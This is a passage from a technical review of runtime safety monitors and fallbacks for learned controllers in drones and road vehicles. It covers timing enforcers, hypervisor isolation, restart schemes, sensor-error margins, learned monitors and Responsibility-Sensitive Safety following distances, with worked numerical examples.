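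The proof did not cover these crashes because it assumes that every process runs on schedule. The researchers used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee this. Late runs may also go unnoticed in normal flight, when nothing depends on the fallback's output. The crash rate on a real drone could be quite different, since it depends on the computer and what else is running. Even so, the researchers' conclusion that the system ensured safety without sacrificing overall performance is too strong.

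Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs at predictable times, would prevent such crashes. They left this for future work. Their proposal is plausible, but such a system can't make programs meet their deadlines if together they need more time than the processor has. The designers would still need worst-case execution times for the decision module, the fallback and everything that can interrupt them.

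### A default command at the deadline

Another remedy is to accept that some programs will be late and prepare a command for that case. De Niz and colleagues call the code that sends this command a temporal enforcer. The monitor described so far corresponds to what they call a logical enforcer, which checks whether a command is safe.

Each program is first given a processor budget. The operating system measures how much time the program uses in each period and pauses it when the budget runs out. This prevents a faulty learned controller from delaying the other programs, but the controller's own command is still missing, so the temporal enforcer supplies one. The system reserves C + E of processor time, where C is the program's worst-case execution time and E is the enforcer's. Once the program has used up C, the enforcer runs and sends a simple command, such as one to hover.

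The late program may finish in the next period and produce a command based on old measurements. Sending that command could undo the enforcer's action. For example, accelerating may be safe when the drone takes a measurement ten metres from the wall, but unsafe a tenth of a second later. The designer therefore has to decide when to discard late commands.

De Niz and colleagues tested the scheme on a small Parrot drone. A person steered it with a game controller, standing in for an unpredictable learned controller, while a laptop checked the commands and a motion-capture system supplied the position. The logical enforcer had to keep the drone inside an invisible fence, but it relied on a general-purpose logic solver, and the researchers could not guarantee the solver's worst-case execution time. Whenever the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover to keep it inside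 the fence. The researchers don't report how often this happened. Because the slow program in this test was the monitor itself, the result shows that temporal enforcers are useful even when the learned controller always produces its commands on time.

The approach requires a default command that is safe in every state where the enforcer may have to send it. This is a strict form of the third premise, because the enforcer has no time to compute a command for the current state. Hovering is a reasonable choice for a drone in open space, as long as the fence leaves enough room to stop. The approach also fails if the operating system crashes, because the operating system measures the budgets and starts the enforcer.

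### Mixed-trust computing

In *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (2019), de Niz, Andersson and colleagues move the temporal enforcer out of the operating system and into a hypervisor, a small program that runs underneath the operating system and controls its access to memory and hardware. The learned controller can still use a full operating system with its drivers and libraries, but neither the controller nor the operating system can alter the code in the hypervisor.

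The logical enforcer remains inside the operating system because it needs the learned controller's command. The hypervisor protects the enforcer's memory, so no other program can change how it checks commands, but the operating system can still delay it. According to the lecture slides *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020), memory protection guarantees a correct value, but that value may still come at the wrong time. The hypervisor therefore has its own hardware timer, which the operating system cannot access.

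Each control cycle works as follows:

1. The learned controller computes a command, and the logical enforcer replaces it if it is unsafe.
2. If the command is ready before the timer expires, the hypervisor sends it on.
3. Otherwise, the temporal enforcer sends the default command, and a further check discards the late one.

The timer must expire early enough for the enforcer to finish before the deadline. If D is the deadline and R is the enforcer's longest response time, including any wait for other trusted code, the timer expires at D − R. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds and a longest response time of 2 milliseconds, the learned controller has 48 milliseconds to produce a command.

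De Niz and colleagues implemented the design on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with only one processor core active. In one test they deliberately crashed the operating system while two control programs were running, one every second and the other every two seconds. Both trusted fallbacks kept running on schedule.

The recording of this test also shows a delay that a designer could easily overlook. The learned part runs at the start of a period and the fallback runs at the end, so after the crash the first fallback ran almost two periods after the start of the last normal run, even though every period contained an output. If the drone in the wall example received commands every 50 milliseconds, this gap could approach 100 milliseconds. A designer who allowed for only one period would set the switching distance almost 0.9 metres too short.

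They also connected real mission and flight computers to a simulated drone. The mission computer sent a desired velocity every 50 milliseconds, and its fallback sent a velocity of zero, which made the drone hover. The design worked in both temporary and permanent failures, though they don't report how many trials they ran. The flight computer, which kept the drone balanced, was a separate unit running the PX4 autopilot. The hypervisor did not protect PX4, so the safety of the whole drone still depended on PX4 working correctly.

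The Software Engineering Institute's project page, *Mixed Trust*, describes videos in which the enforcer catches a dropping drone and a drone keeps hovering after an operating-system crash. The demonstrations are useful but do not show how often the mechanism works. *Mixed-Trust Computing*, a 2025 journal article by de Niz and colleagues, covers the same design.

This protection uses processor capacity. No ordinary program can interrupt the trusted code, so a control loop that must run very often may miss its deadline while it waits. De Niz and colleagues generated sets of ten programs at random and calculated how many would always meet their deadlines. The proportion began to fall once the load exceeded about 20%, far below the 69% at which ordinary rate-monotonic scheduling still guarantees that every deadline is met. The protection is also guaranteed only if the hypervisor and both enforcers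 are correct and the processor works.

### A separate computer for the fallback

If the processor may fail, the fallback needs separate hardware. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) extends Simplex to cover faults in the operating system and the microprocessor as well as in the control program. Its design process generates a hardware description of the trusted part, which engineers can turn into a circuit. Bak and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum, where it withstood deliberate faults in the controller software and the operating system. They also applied it to a heart pacemaker.

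The circuit does not have to share a processor with the learned controller, so the controller cannot take away the circuit's computing time by crashing or entering an endless loop. This removes most of the scheduling delay. The decision logic must still be correct. In a master's thesis from the same year, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak used model checking, an automated search through all the states of a design, to help verify this logic for an industrial system.

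A second core on the same chip is a poor substitute for separate hardware. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) point out that the cores of most commercial chips share many resources, and that a fault in a core with the highest privileges can change the clock or power settings of the whole chip. They conclude that full isolation requires two boards.

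Using two boards adds weight and power consumption, and a small drone can tolerate little of either. One way to save hardware is to let two computers with different jobs back each other up. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* reports a prototype in which one unit takes over an emergency version of the other's work. The prototype had a four-millisecond control cycle and took at most five milliseconds to detect the failure, start the fallback and restore the stored state. For the drone in the wall example, an extra five milliseconds would add about nine centimetres to the switching distance. However, the prototype had only 256 bits of state to restore, and a vehicle that tracks many moving objects would have far more.

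Separate hardware works only if the fallback can reach the sensors and actuators when the main computer fails. If all measurements pass through the main computer, the fallback receives none after that computer crashes. A fault in a shared power supply or motor connection could also disable both the main controller and the fallback.

### Restarting in operation

The cheapest remedy needs only one processor and a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software resets the timer before it expires. The computer then loads clean copies of all its programs from read-only memory. This can clear a crash of unknown cause, but the vehicle keeps moving during the restart.

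In the design by Jagtap and colleagues, the actuators hold the last command during a restart. The monitor therefore accepts a command only if it meets three conditions:

1. After one control cycle, the vehicle will be in a state from which the fallback can continue safely.
2. The same will be true if the computer restarts at the end of that cycle and the command stays in force until the restart is complete.
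3. The vehicle will not enter an unsafe state at any time in between.

The fallback's commands must satisfy these conditions too. The longer the restart takes, the fewer states allow this, and for some vehicles there may be no such state.

Suppose the drone's control cycle lasts 0.05 seconds and a restart takes half a second. If there are no other delays, the monitor must allow for the drone following its last command for 0.55 seconds. At 8 m/s, it would have to reject full acceleration towards the wall at any distance below 16 metres, but could accept a command to coast down to 9.7 metres. Braking also needs care, because if the drone is flying at 1 m/s and the computer restarts just after commanding full braking, the drone will be flying backwards at 2.3 m/s when the restart ends.

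In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues try to make restarts so short that the fallback still meets its normal deadline. In their design, the fallback runs first and places its command in the actuator's buffer. The learned controller runs next, and the decision module replaces the stored command only if the new one is safe. If the learned controller or the decision module is late, the safe command is already in the buffer. In SOTER, by contrast, the fallback still had to run after the switch.

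A restart also destroys unfinished work. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three programs that need 1, 2 and 4 units of processor time every 3, 8 and 22 units, respectively. Normally, the longest program finishes within 12 units of its start. But if the computer restarts just as all three are about to finish, all three must begin again and the longest misses its deadline at 22, even if the restart itself takes no time. Letting the longest program complete its last unit without interruption solves the problem in this example, but forbidding all interruptions does not, because short, urgent programs then wait too long for long ones. To guarantee safety, the designer must include both the restart time and the repeated work in the response-time calculation.

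Both designs assume that faults are not too frequent. Jagtap and colleagues require that, after the computer has started up, no new fault occur for as long as the restart took, so that the fallback can run at least once. Abdi and colleagues require enough time between faults for the critical programs to run through their whole repeating pattern. A bug that crashes the computer immediately after every restart would violate both conditions. Both designs also assume that a fault can stop the fallback from sending commands but cannot change the commands it sends. The watchdog detects a missing result, but it would accept a wrong one that arrived on time.

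Jagtap and colleagues tested their design on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom, deliberately introducing software faults. A free-flying quadrotor is a harder case because it soon tips over if its rotor speeds stay fixed. Restarting is therefore more practical for a computer that only sends desired velocities, while a separate flight controller keeps the drone level.

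## Errors in what the monitor senses and recognises

A real monitor works from estimates of the drone's distance from the wall and its speed, not the exact values assumed so far. If those estimates are wrong, a check that finishes on time can still give the wrong answer.

### Adding known errors to the margin

If the errors have known limits, the monitor can simply assume the worst. Suppose the estimated distance is wrong by at most ε_d and the estimated speed by at most ε_v. The wall may then be nearer than it seems and the drone faster. If d(v) is the switching distance derived earlier, the monitor should override when the estimated distance falls to

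d(v + ε_v) + ε_d.

With position errors of up to 5 centimetres, speed errors of up to 0.1 m/s and the usual delay of 0.1 seconds, the switching distance at 8 m/s grows from 6.99 to 7.20 metres. Three quarters of the increase comes from the speed error, because a drone flying faster than measured needs more room to brake. If the drone relied on a satellite receiver and the errors could reach 2 metres and 0.5 m/s, it would have to switch at 9.78 metres. Most of the flight tests described so far used motion-capture cameras to measure position, so they hardly tested this part of the margin.

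A limit on the error is hard to establish. State estimators usually report a standard deviation, which describes the typical error, not the largest possible one. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the designer sets ε_d at three standard deviations, the wall will be nearer than the monitor allows for in 0.135% of checks. At 20 checks a second, that is once every 37 seconds on average. Most of these errors exceed ε_d only slightly and last for a single check. A lasting bias, for example from a misaligned map, is more dangerous because taking more measurements does not average it out.

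### Objects that the sensors miss

The margin is a distance added to an obstacle's measured position to allow for measurement error, so it does not protect against an obstacle that the sensors never detected. If the drone's camera misses a glass door five metres ahead and the nearest detected object is 30 metres away, the monitor calculates as if the nearest obstacle were 30 metres away, less a metre or two for the margin.

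A detector that misses a glass door in one image will probably miss it in the next, because the door looks much the same in both. Checking more images therefore helps less than it would if the misses were independent. With independent misses, a detector that missed an object in 10% of images would miss it in all five images of a sequence only once in 100,000 sequences.

The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes small sensor noise from events such as a sensor outage or a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. It models such an event as a change of mode, which can alter the vehicle's dynamics, its measurements or the set of states that count as safe. When something blocks the view, the safe set shrinks to allow for whatever may be hidden.

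The drone must fly slowly enough to stop within the space its sensors can see. If they can see only five metres ahead, its speed should not exceed 6.6 m/s. This limit is enough for stationary obstacles, but to allow for a person who might step out, the designer must also assume how fast people move. The rule works because the monitor can identify the space its sensors cannot see. It fails when the sensors report a glass door as empty space, because the monitor then does not slow the drone.

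### When the controller and the monitor share a wrong position

Suppose the drone's position estimate has drifted, so that the wall is three metres nearer than the computer calculates. The learned controller and the monitor both use this estimate, so both treat a collision course as safe. The monitor overrides the controller at an estimated distance of 6.99 metres, when the wall is actually 3.99 metres away. If the learned controller accelerates until braking takes effect, the drone hits the wall at 6 m/s.

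When a drone's estimated position is three metres from its real one, the controller, monitor and fallback can all work as designed, but the proof by induction holds only for a drone at the estimated position. A second copy of the monitor would give the same result as the first, and so would a better algorithm using the same data.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a general form of this limit for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. If a safe and an unsafe sequence of events produce identical measurements, no monitor can tell them apart, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, so it must either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one.

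The drone therefore needs another source of information. If two sensors give different distances, the monitor cannot determine which is right, but it can act on the shorter one. Al-Eryani recommends a more general form of this approach, in which the monitor acts on the worst state consistent with the measurements. However, a sensor that reads too short can then stop the drone unnecessarily. With three sensors, two good ones can outvote a faulty one, as long as the sensors do not fail together.

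### What an independent sensor costs

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicating the computer leaves the vehicle open to faults that affect both copies. Different algorithms or types of sensor have fewer failures in common, but they may still share some. Fog, for example, can degrade both a camera and a laser scanner.

On a small drone, the main drawback of adding a sensor is its mass. By a standard approximation, the power needed to hover rises with mass to the power of 1.5. If a 100-gram sensor is added to a one-kilogram drone with the same rotors and battery, hovering takes 15% more power and flight time falls by about 13%, not counting the electricity the sensor uses. The extra mass makes almost no difference to a car, but its designers have to consider the sensor's price, the computing needed to process its data, and the work of keeping it clean and aligned.

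However, the monitor may not need a full second set of sensors. Al-Eryani shows that it needs only enough trustworthy measurements to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, and this can take much less information than the full state. For the drone and the wall, a rangefinder pointing in the direction of flight would be enough. A drifting position estimate would not affect it, but it would have to measure beyond the switching distance of about seven metres, and it would miss an obstacle to the side.

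Sensors already on board can also check one another. An accelerometer can expose a sudden jump in a satellite position, as in the RTLola monitor described earlier. It is poor at detecting slow drift, because a constant error of 0.05 m/s² grows into a position error of 2.5 metres within ten seconds. Such checks have reached passenger aircraft designs. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* describes how Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues integrated a monitor for hazardous situations and system faults into Volocopter's electric multirotors. For a small drone, these checks and one simple rangefinder are probably better value than a second copy of the main camera system.

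### What different monitors watch

The monitors discussed so far mostly track the vehicle's physical state. Others check the learned component or the assumptions behind the safety proof. An alarm means something different for each kind of monitor.

| What the monitor watches | Typical test | Meaning of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | Could the vehicle leave the recoverable set before the next check? | The fallback must act now | Anything absent from the state estimate |
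| Unfamiliar inputs | How far is this image from the training data? | The network is outside the conditions it learned | Mistakes on familiar inputs |
| Network uncertainty | Do several separately trained networks agree? | The output is doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Model assumptions | Do measured accelerations match the model? | The proof may no longer apply | Assumptions that nobody monitors |

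Fisac and colleagues' confidence check, which kept their quadrotor away from the fan, belongs in the last row. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to several assumptions. They write the condition for safety as a logical formula over the assumptions, estimate the probability that each one holds, and combine the estimates. In two case studies, the combined monitor predicted safety violations, and its probabilities were more accurate than the separate estimates.

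If a proof needs both good position data and moderate wind, and each assumption has a 95% probability of holding, the probability that both hold is 90.25% if they are independent. If they are not assumed to be independent, that probability could be anywhere from 90% to 95%. With ten such assumptions, the lower limit falls to 50%.

A violated assumption does not always cause an accident. For example, the wind may exceed the modelled limit while the drone is far from any obstacle. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore begin their position paper by working out how violations of the assumptions relate to violations of safety.

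### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares the network's inputs in operation with those it received in training. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a method that measures the distance between the two distributions and raises an alert when that distance exceeds a threshold.

Comparing camera images with the training data does not reliably show whether a vehicle is in danger. A drone trained only over grass would receive very unfamiliar images while flying high over an empty snowfield, though it would be in no danger. A drone flying at 8 m/s in the corridor where it was trained would still receive familiar images five metres from the end wall, when it could no longer stop. The comparison would also not reveal if a network had learned the wrong response to a common scene.

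A network's own confidence is weak evidence that its output is correct. Robertson and Manghwani (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, note that networks can be badly wrong, with high confidence, outside the context in which they were trained. Agreement among several networks is somewhat better evidence, but networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

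A review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that methods for unfamiliar inputs rely mainly on tests, whereas methods for physical hazards often come with formal guarantees. Safety requirements for images are hard to write down, which helps explain the difference. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a statistical guarantee instead. It depends on the monitor's confidence that an input is safe and on how likely the monitor is to classify future inputs with confidence. The second part is needed because a monitor that rejected every input would be safe but of no use.

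A camera supplies many images a second, so even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. It is therefore better to respond to an unfamiliar image by slowing down or widening the margin than by making an emergency stop. Another option is to predict the consequences of the network's errors. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, use probabilistic forecasts to predict safety violations of the whole system without needing access to the learned component's internals.

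### A learned decision to open the parachute

A monitor can itself be learned. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to decide when a simulated six-rotor drone should stop its rotors and open a parachute. The drone had to follow a planned route inside a box-shaped region of airspace. Without a monitor, random winds blew it out of the box in about a quarter of flights.

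The simulator used more than 250 variables to describe the drone and its surroundings, but the monitor used only nine: the drone's speed and its distance to the edge of the box along each of three axes, the wind along two axes, and whether the parachute was open. It multiplied these by learned weights to score two options, "continue" and "deploy", and chose the one with the higher score. Lazarus and colleagues avoided a deep network because they wanted a monitor that engineers could understand and verify.

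Training the monitor by trial and error was difficult because opening the parachute ends the mission. With a 0.1% chance of random deployment at each step, the parachute would open in 63% of 1,000-step flights. In the first attempts, the monitor deployed it in every flight and so never learned what a successful mission looked like. The researchers therefore obtained the initial weights from flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge, and then continued training from those weights.

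The learned monitor consistently struck a better balance between keeping the drone in the box and avoiding parachute deployments than the fixed-distance rule did. However, that rule is a weak baseline because it treats a drone drifting along the edge like one rushing towards it. A switching distance that depended on speed would have been a harder test. The simulated parachute also affected only vertical motion, whereas a real one would drift with the wind and might carry the drone out of the box.

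The experiment does not guarantee safety, because the training reward allowed the monitor to accept some risk. It subtracted one point if the drone left the box and α points if the monitor opened the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside and the monitor had only one chance to decide, opening it would improve the expected reward only when the probability of leaving exceeded α. With α = 0.1, an ideally trained monitor would let the drone continue at a 9% risk of leaving. Lazarus and colleagues left a combined safety analysis of the drone and monitor for future work.

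A monitor can use learned switching logic and still have a safety proof. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) report in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that their learned logic can guarantee safety in aircraft simulations while leaving the experimental controller in charge for longer than existing methods do. A simple way to preserve a guarantee is to let the learned monitor override earlier than the proved boundary but never later. Its mistakes can then interrupt the mission but cannot cause a missed hazard, as long as the four premises hold.

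Learned monitors can also do more than switch to a single fallback. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to choose among several controllers according to the situation. They report better safety and performance in two simulated driving scenarios than with monitors that ignored the context. Robertson and Manghwani trained both the monitor and the recovery controller for a quadrotor flipped by a gust. The controller learned either to turn the vehicle upright or, when it was too low for that, to fly it upside down with the rotors reversed. The researchers ran out of time before they could show that its training in a simple simulator would transfer to a more realistic one or to a real quadrotor.

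### Checking a neural certificate during operation

A network can learn the barrier function instead of learning when to switch. It is then called a neural certificate, because it proves safety if it is non-negative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is non-negative. Training makes these conditions likely to hold, but the proof is invalid if they fail in even one small region.

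Checking a certificate over the whole state space beforehand soon becomes impractical as the certificate grows. In tests reported in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025), a verification program needed 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not finished after two hours. The paper proposes checking only the states that the vehicle could soon reach, during operation. This takes far less work because the vehicle follows only one path through the state space.

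At each step, their monitor works as follows:

1. Calculate a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach within the look-ahead time, given the limits on its commands.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, let the controller continue.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for the certificate's boundary, where its value is zero.
4. Check the certificate's conditions there and in neighbouring parts of the boundary within the region. If any condition fails, trigger the fallback.

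Step 4 is fast because each neuron in this type of network outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. This divides the state space into pieces in which the whole network is a linear formula, so within one piece the monitor only has to check a set of linear inequalities.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions will hold for a chosen time h. The proof requires that the calculated region contain every reachable state, that the check of the conditions be exact, and that each calculation finish before the next observation. If observations are ε seconds apart, the monitor must check h + 2ε ahead. One interval passes while it computes a result, and that result must remain valid for another interval while it computes the next. SOTER checks two periods ahead for a similar reason.

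The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with a six-dimensional state and a check every 0.1 seconds. Runs began from 323 random starting points. One certificate, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, had already failed the check of the whole state space. With a look-ahead of 4 seconds, the monitor found a violation in 5 of the 323 runs, and with 20 seconds it found one in 181. A violation means that the proof fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that the satellite would have crashed.

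Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, within the 100-millisecond interval. But the theorem requires every check to finish on time, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a check near the certificate's boundary may need to examine many pieces. Without a worst-case execution time, the guarantee depends on observed timing. The guarantee also assumes an accurate state and a model that covers the vehicle's motion, and it doesn't show that the fallback can recover from where the alarm occurs. Using the method on a drone would require a reachable-set calculation that allows for wind and measurement errors.

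The same kind of monitor can help during development. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses the violations a monitor finds as new training examples, and repeats the process until the monitor finds no more. This improves the network but proves nothing about states that the test runs never visited.

### Treating the monitor as an imperfect sensor

Even if missed hazards are unavoidable, designers can estimate how often they will occur. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) treats the monitor as a sensor with measured rates of missed hazards and false overrides, and a random detection delay. Kaczmarek uses these quantities to derive an upper limit on the risk of failure over a given period.

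A simple calculation of this kind, which is not Kaczmarek's own, shows how the quantities interact. Let β be the probability that the monitor misses a hazard, D the delay before the fallback acts, and T the time available. If the fallback always works when it acts in time, the probability that a hazard leads to a failure is

p = β + (1 − β) × P(D > T).

If hazards arise λ times an hour and the monitor fails to prevent a failure in each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in H hours is at most λHp. Suppose a drone meets two hazards an hour, and its monitor misses 1% of them and reacts too late to 2% of the rest. Then p is about 3%, and a failure occurs about every 17 hours on average. Halving the late reactions would reduce p by about a third, compared with a sixth for halving the missed hazards.

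The number of false overrides depends on the number of checks. At 20 checks a second, a monitor that wrongly overrides at one check in 10,000 does so about seven times an hour. Since the drone meets two real hazards an hour, nearly four out of five overrides would be unnecessary.

Designers can usually improve a monitor's false-alarm rate, missed-alarm rate or detection delay by making one of the others worse. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with faults in networks of sensor stations, measures all three together, because a more sensitive detector tends to react sooner but raise more false alarms. One of its comparisons fixes the share of missed faults at 5% and compares false alarms and delay. Vehicle monitors should also be assessed on all three, since a high detection rate is of little use if the alarms come too late.

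A success rate for the whole system cannot replace these measurements. Kaczmarek reports in *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* that an agent with a safety supervisor completed 92% of its missions under combined faults, in tests that included the real processor. That figure depends on both the agent and the supervisor, so readers cannot tell from it how many hazards the supervisor missed.

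The model also needs error rates specific to each kind of hazard. In the drifting-position example, the same fault creates the danger and hides it, so the monitor misses nearly every such hazard even if it misses only 1% of hazards overall. Deliberate interference is worse because, as Al-Eryani argues, when an attacker chooses when and how to falsify the measurements, the monitor has no fixed error rate that a designer could measure beforehand.

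## Trajectory checks and fallback manoeuvres in road vehicles

Unlike the fixed wall in the earlier drone examples, most obstacles on a road are other vehicles, whose drivers react to what the automated car does. If the monitor brakes hard to avoid the car in front, the driver behind may not stop in time.

A safe fallback is also harder to find, because stopping is safe in a parking bay, less safe in a city lane, and very dangerous just past a bend on a motorway. Whether a car is in a recoverable state therefore depends on the place and the traffic as well as its speed and brakes.

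A road vehicle's monitor usually checks a planned trajectory several seconds long instead of a single motor command. If the planner produces ten four-second trajectories a second, about 40 successive plans cover each moment before it arrives, so a later check can catch an error that an earlier one missed. But the monitor has to predict four seconds of other people's driving. If another car may brake or accelerate at 3 m/s², its position is uncertain by 1.5 metres in either direction after one second and by 24 metres after four. A monitor that kept all that space clear would hardly let the car move in traffic, so its designers have to assume that other drivers behave reasonably.

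### A rule for following another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt to write such assumptions down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim for a car that never causes an accident and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They do not promise that the car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

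RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car should not hit another car from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and it should avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, suppose a car travelling at speed v_r follows another at speed v_f. The front car may brake at up to b_f. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_r or harder.

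The distance the rear car needs to stop is the drone's switching distance, with ρ in place of τ and b_r in place of b. But the front car, unlike a wall, travels at least v_f²/2b_f before it comes to rest, so the gap only has to cover the difference:

d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The required gap is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 = 39.1 metres, which the rear car covers in 1.3 seconds. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

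| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 50.3 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 60.1 m |
| Rear car can count on only 4 m/s² | 79.1 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 95.3 m |

When the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous under RSS and the car must make a "proper response". After at most ρ seconds, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction, like the one for recoverable states. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, points out that the car can behave arbitrarily during the response time, and that the worst case is acceleration at the maximum rate. This makes the rule suitable for supervising a learned planner.

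The car calculates a separate upper limit on its acceleration for each other road user and obeys the lowest. The calculation is quick, and the limits never conflict because none of them requires the car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a duty to accelerate away from a fast car behind could conflict with the duty to brake for a slow one ahead.

### What the rule needs from other drivers

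The rear car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. If it keeps 39.1 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car will hit it at 11.6 m/s, about 42 km/h. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops even faster. The rule is safer if it is set for harder braking by the front car, but other drivers are then more likely to cut into the longer gaps, and at the extreme traffic stops flowing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the braking values. That would settle who is responsible for a collision, but it would not prevent one if the front car braked harder than the set value.

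The proof also holds only if the rear car's guaranteed braking is gentler than the front car's hardest braking. Otherwise the gap may be smallest while both cars are still moving, and the formula gives too short a distance. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the front one brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear driver holds a steady speed for 1.5 seconds before braking at 6 m/s². The formula gives 7.5 metres, but the rear driver needs 13.5. A designer could make this error by assuming that an automated car brakes hard and that all other cars brake gently.

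When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to stop, so the required distance includes both stopping distances. The car on the wrong side must brake harder. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², the required distance is 79.5 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety theorems for traffic in the same and in opposite directions. It treats the two cases separately, assuming that a car stops and changes gear before it reverses.

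### Checkers in the companies' own designs

RSS gives engineers a checker they can write down and prove correct, at least on paper. Companies describe their own checkers less specifically.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a separate validation layer on board the company's driverless taxis. The layer checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo argues that a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is too hard to understand, and calls the separate layer essential for expanding driverless service safely.

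Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This differs considerably from the Simplex idea of a checker simple enough to verify. Waymo may mean that learned components interpret the scene and fixed rules then judge the trajectory. Engineers could then verify the rules, but the result would still depend on the networks recognising objects correctly. If a network also decides whether a trajectory is acceptable, the checker is itself an unproved component, and the safety argument becomes statistical.

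A statistical argument for the safety of a planner and its checker depends on how independent their errors are. If the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of these, one will get through every million miles. But if both systems misread the same unusual scenes, the checker might miss half, and one would get through every 20,000 miles. A high detection rate in ordinary tests would not rule this out.

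As with the learned monitors described earlier, the layer could still provide a firm guarantee if its learned part could only add rejections to those of the fixed rules. Waymo's phrase "hard physics-based constraints" is compatible with such a design, but its description of the layer does not establish whether Waymo uses it. The description also includes no figures for rejected trajectories, missed hazards or false overrides. The 200 million miles are evidence about the whole vehicle, since a very good planner with a useless checker could have the same record. Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to find poor driving in road and simulator data and improve the software, but it does not override the car.

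NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes Halos, announced in March 2025, as a system covering the company's automotive chips, software and safety research, including an "advanced algorithmic safety layer". Halos is much broader than a runtime monitor, and it is unclear from that phrase alone how the layer would override a trajectory. Halos also includes a laboratory that inspects partners' products against automotive standards. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the laboratory, which is independent evidence that it is competent to inspect products, but not that a car using Halos avoids collisions.

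Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes its Collision Avoidance System as a separate check that runs alongside the main driving software and can brake for an imminent collision. This is closer to the original Simplex idea, because detecting an obstacle takes less understanding than judging whether a manoeuvre is lawful. Because the check is simpler, it also covers fewer dangers than Waymo claims to cover. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither measures how well the system works.

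### Scoring trajectories inside the learned model

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety check inside the driving network. The network starts with 256 typical trajectories, adjusts them to the scene and keeps the 128 most promising. For each one, it predicts how nearby road users would move if the car followed it. It estimates the probability of avoiding each road user at each half-second step, and of staying on the drivable part of the road. It combines these estimates with scores for progress, comfort and similarity to human driving, and picks the trajectory with the highest total.

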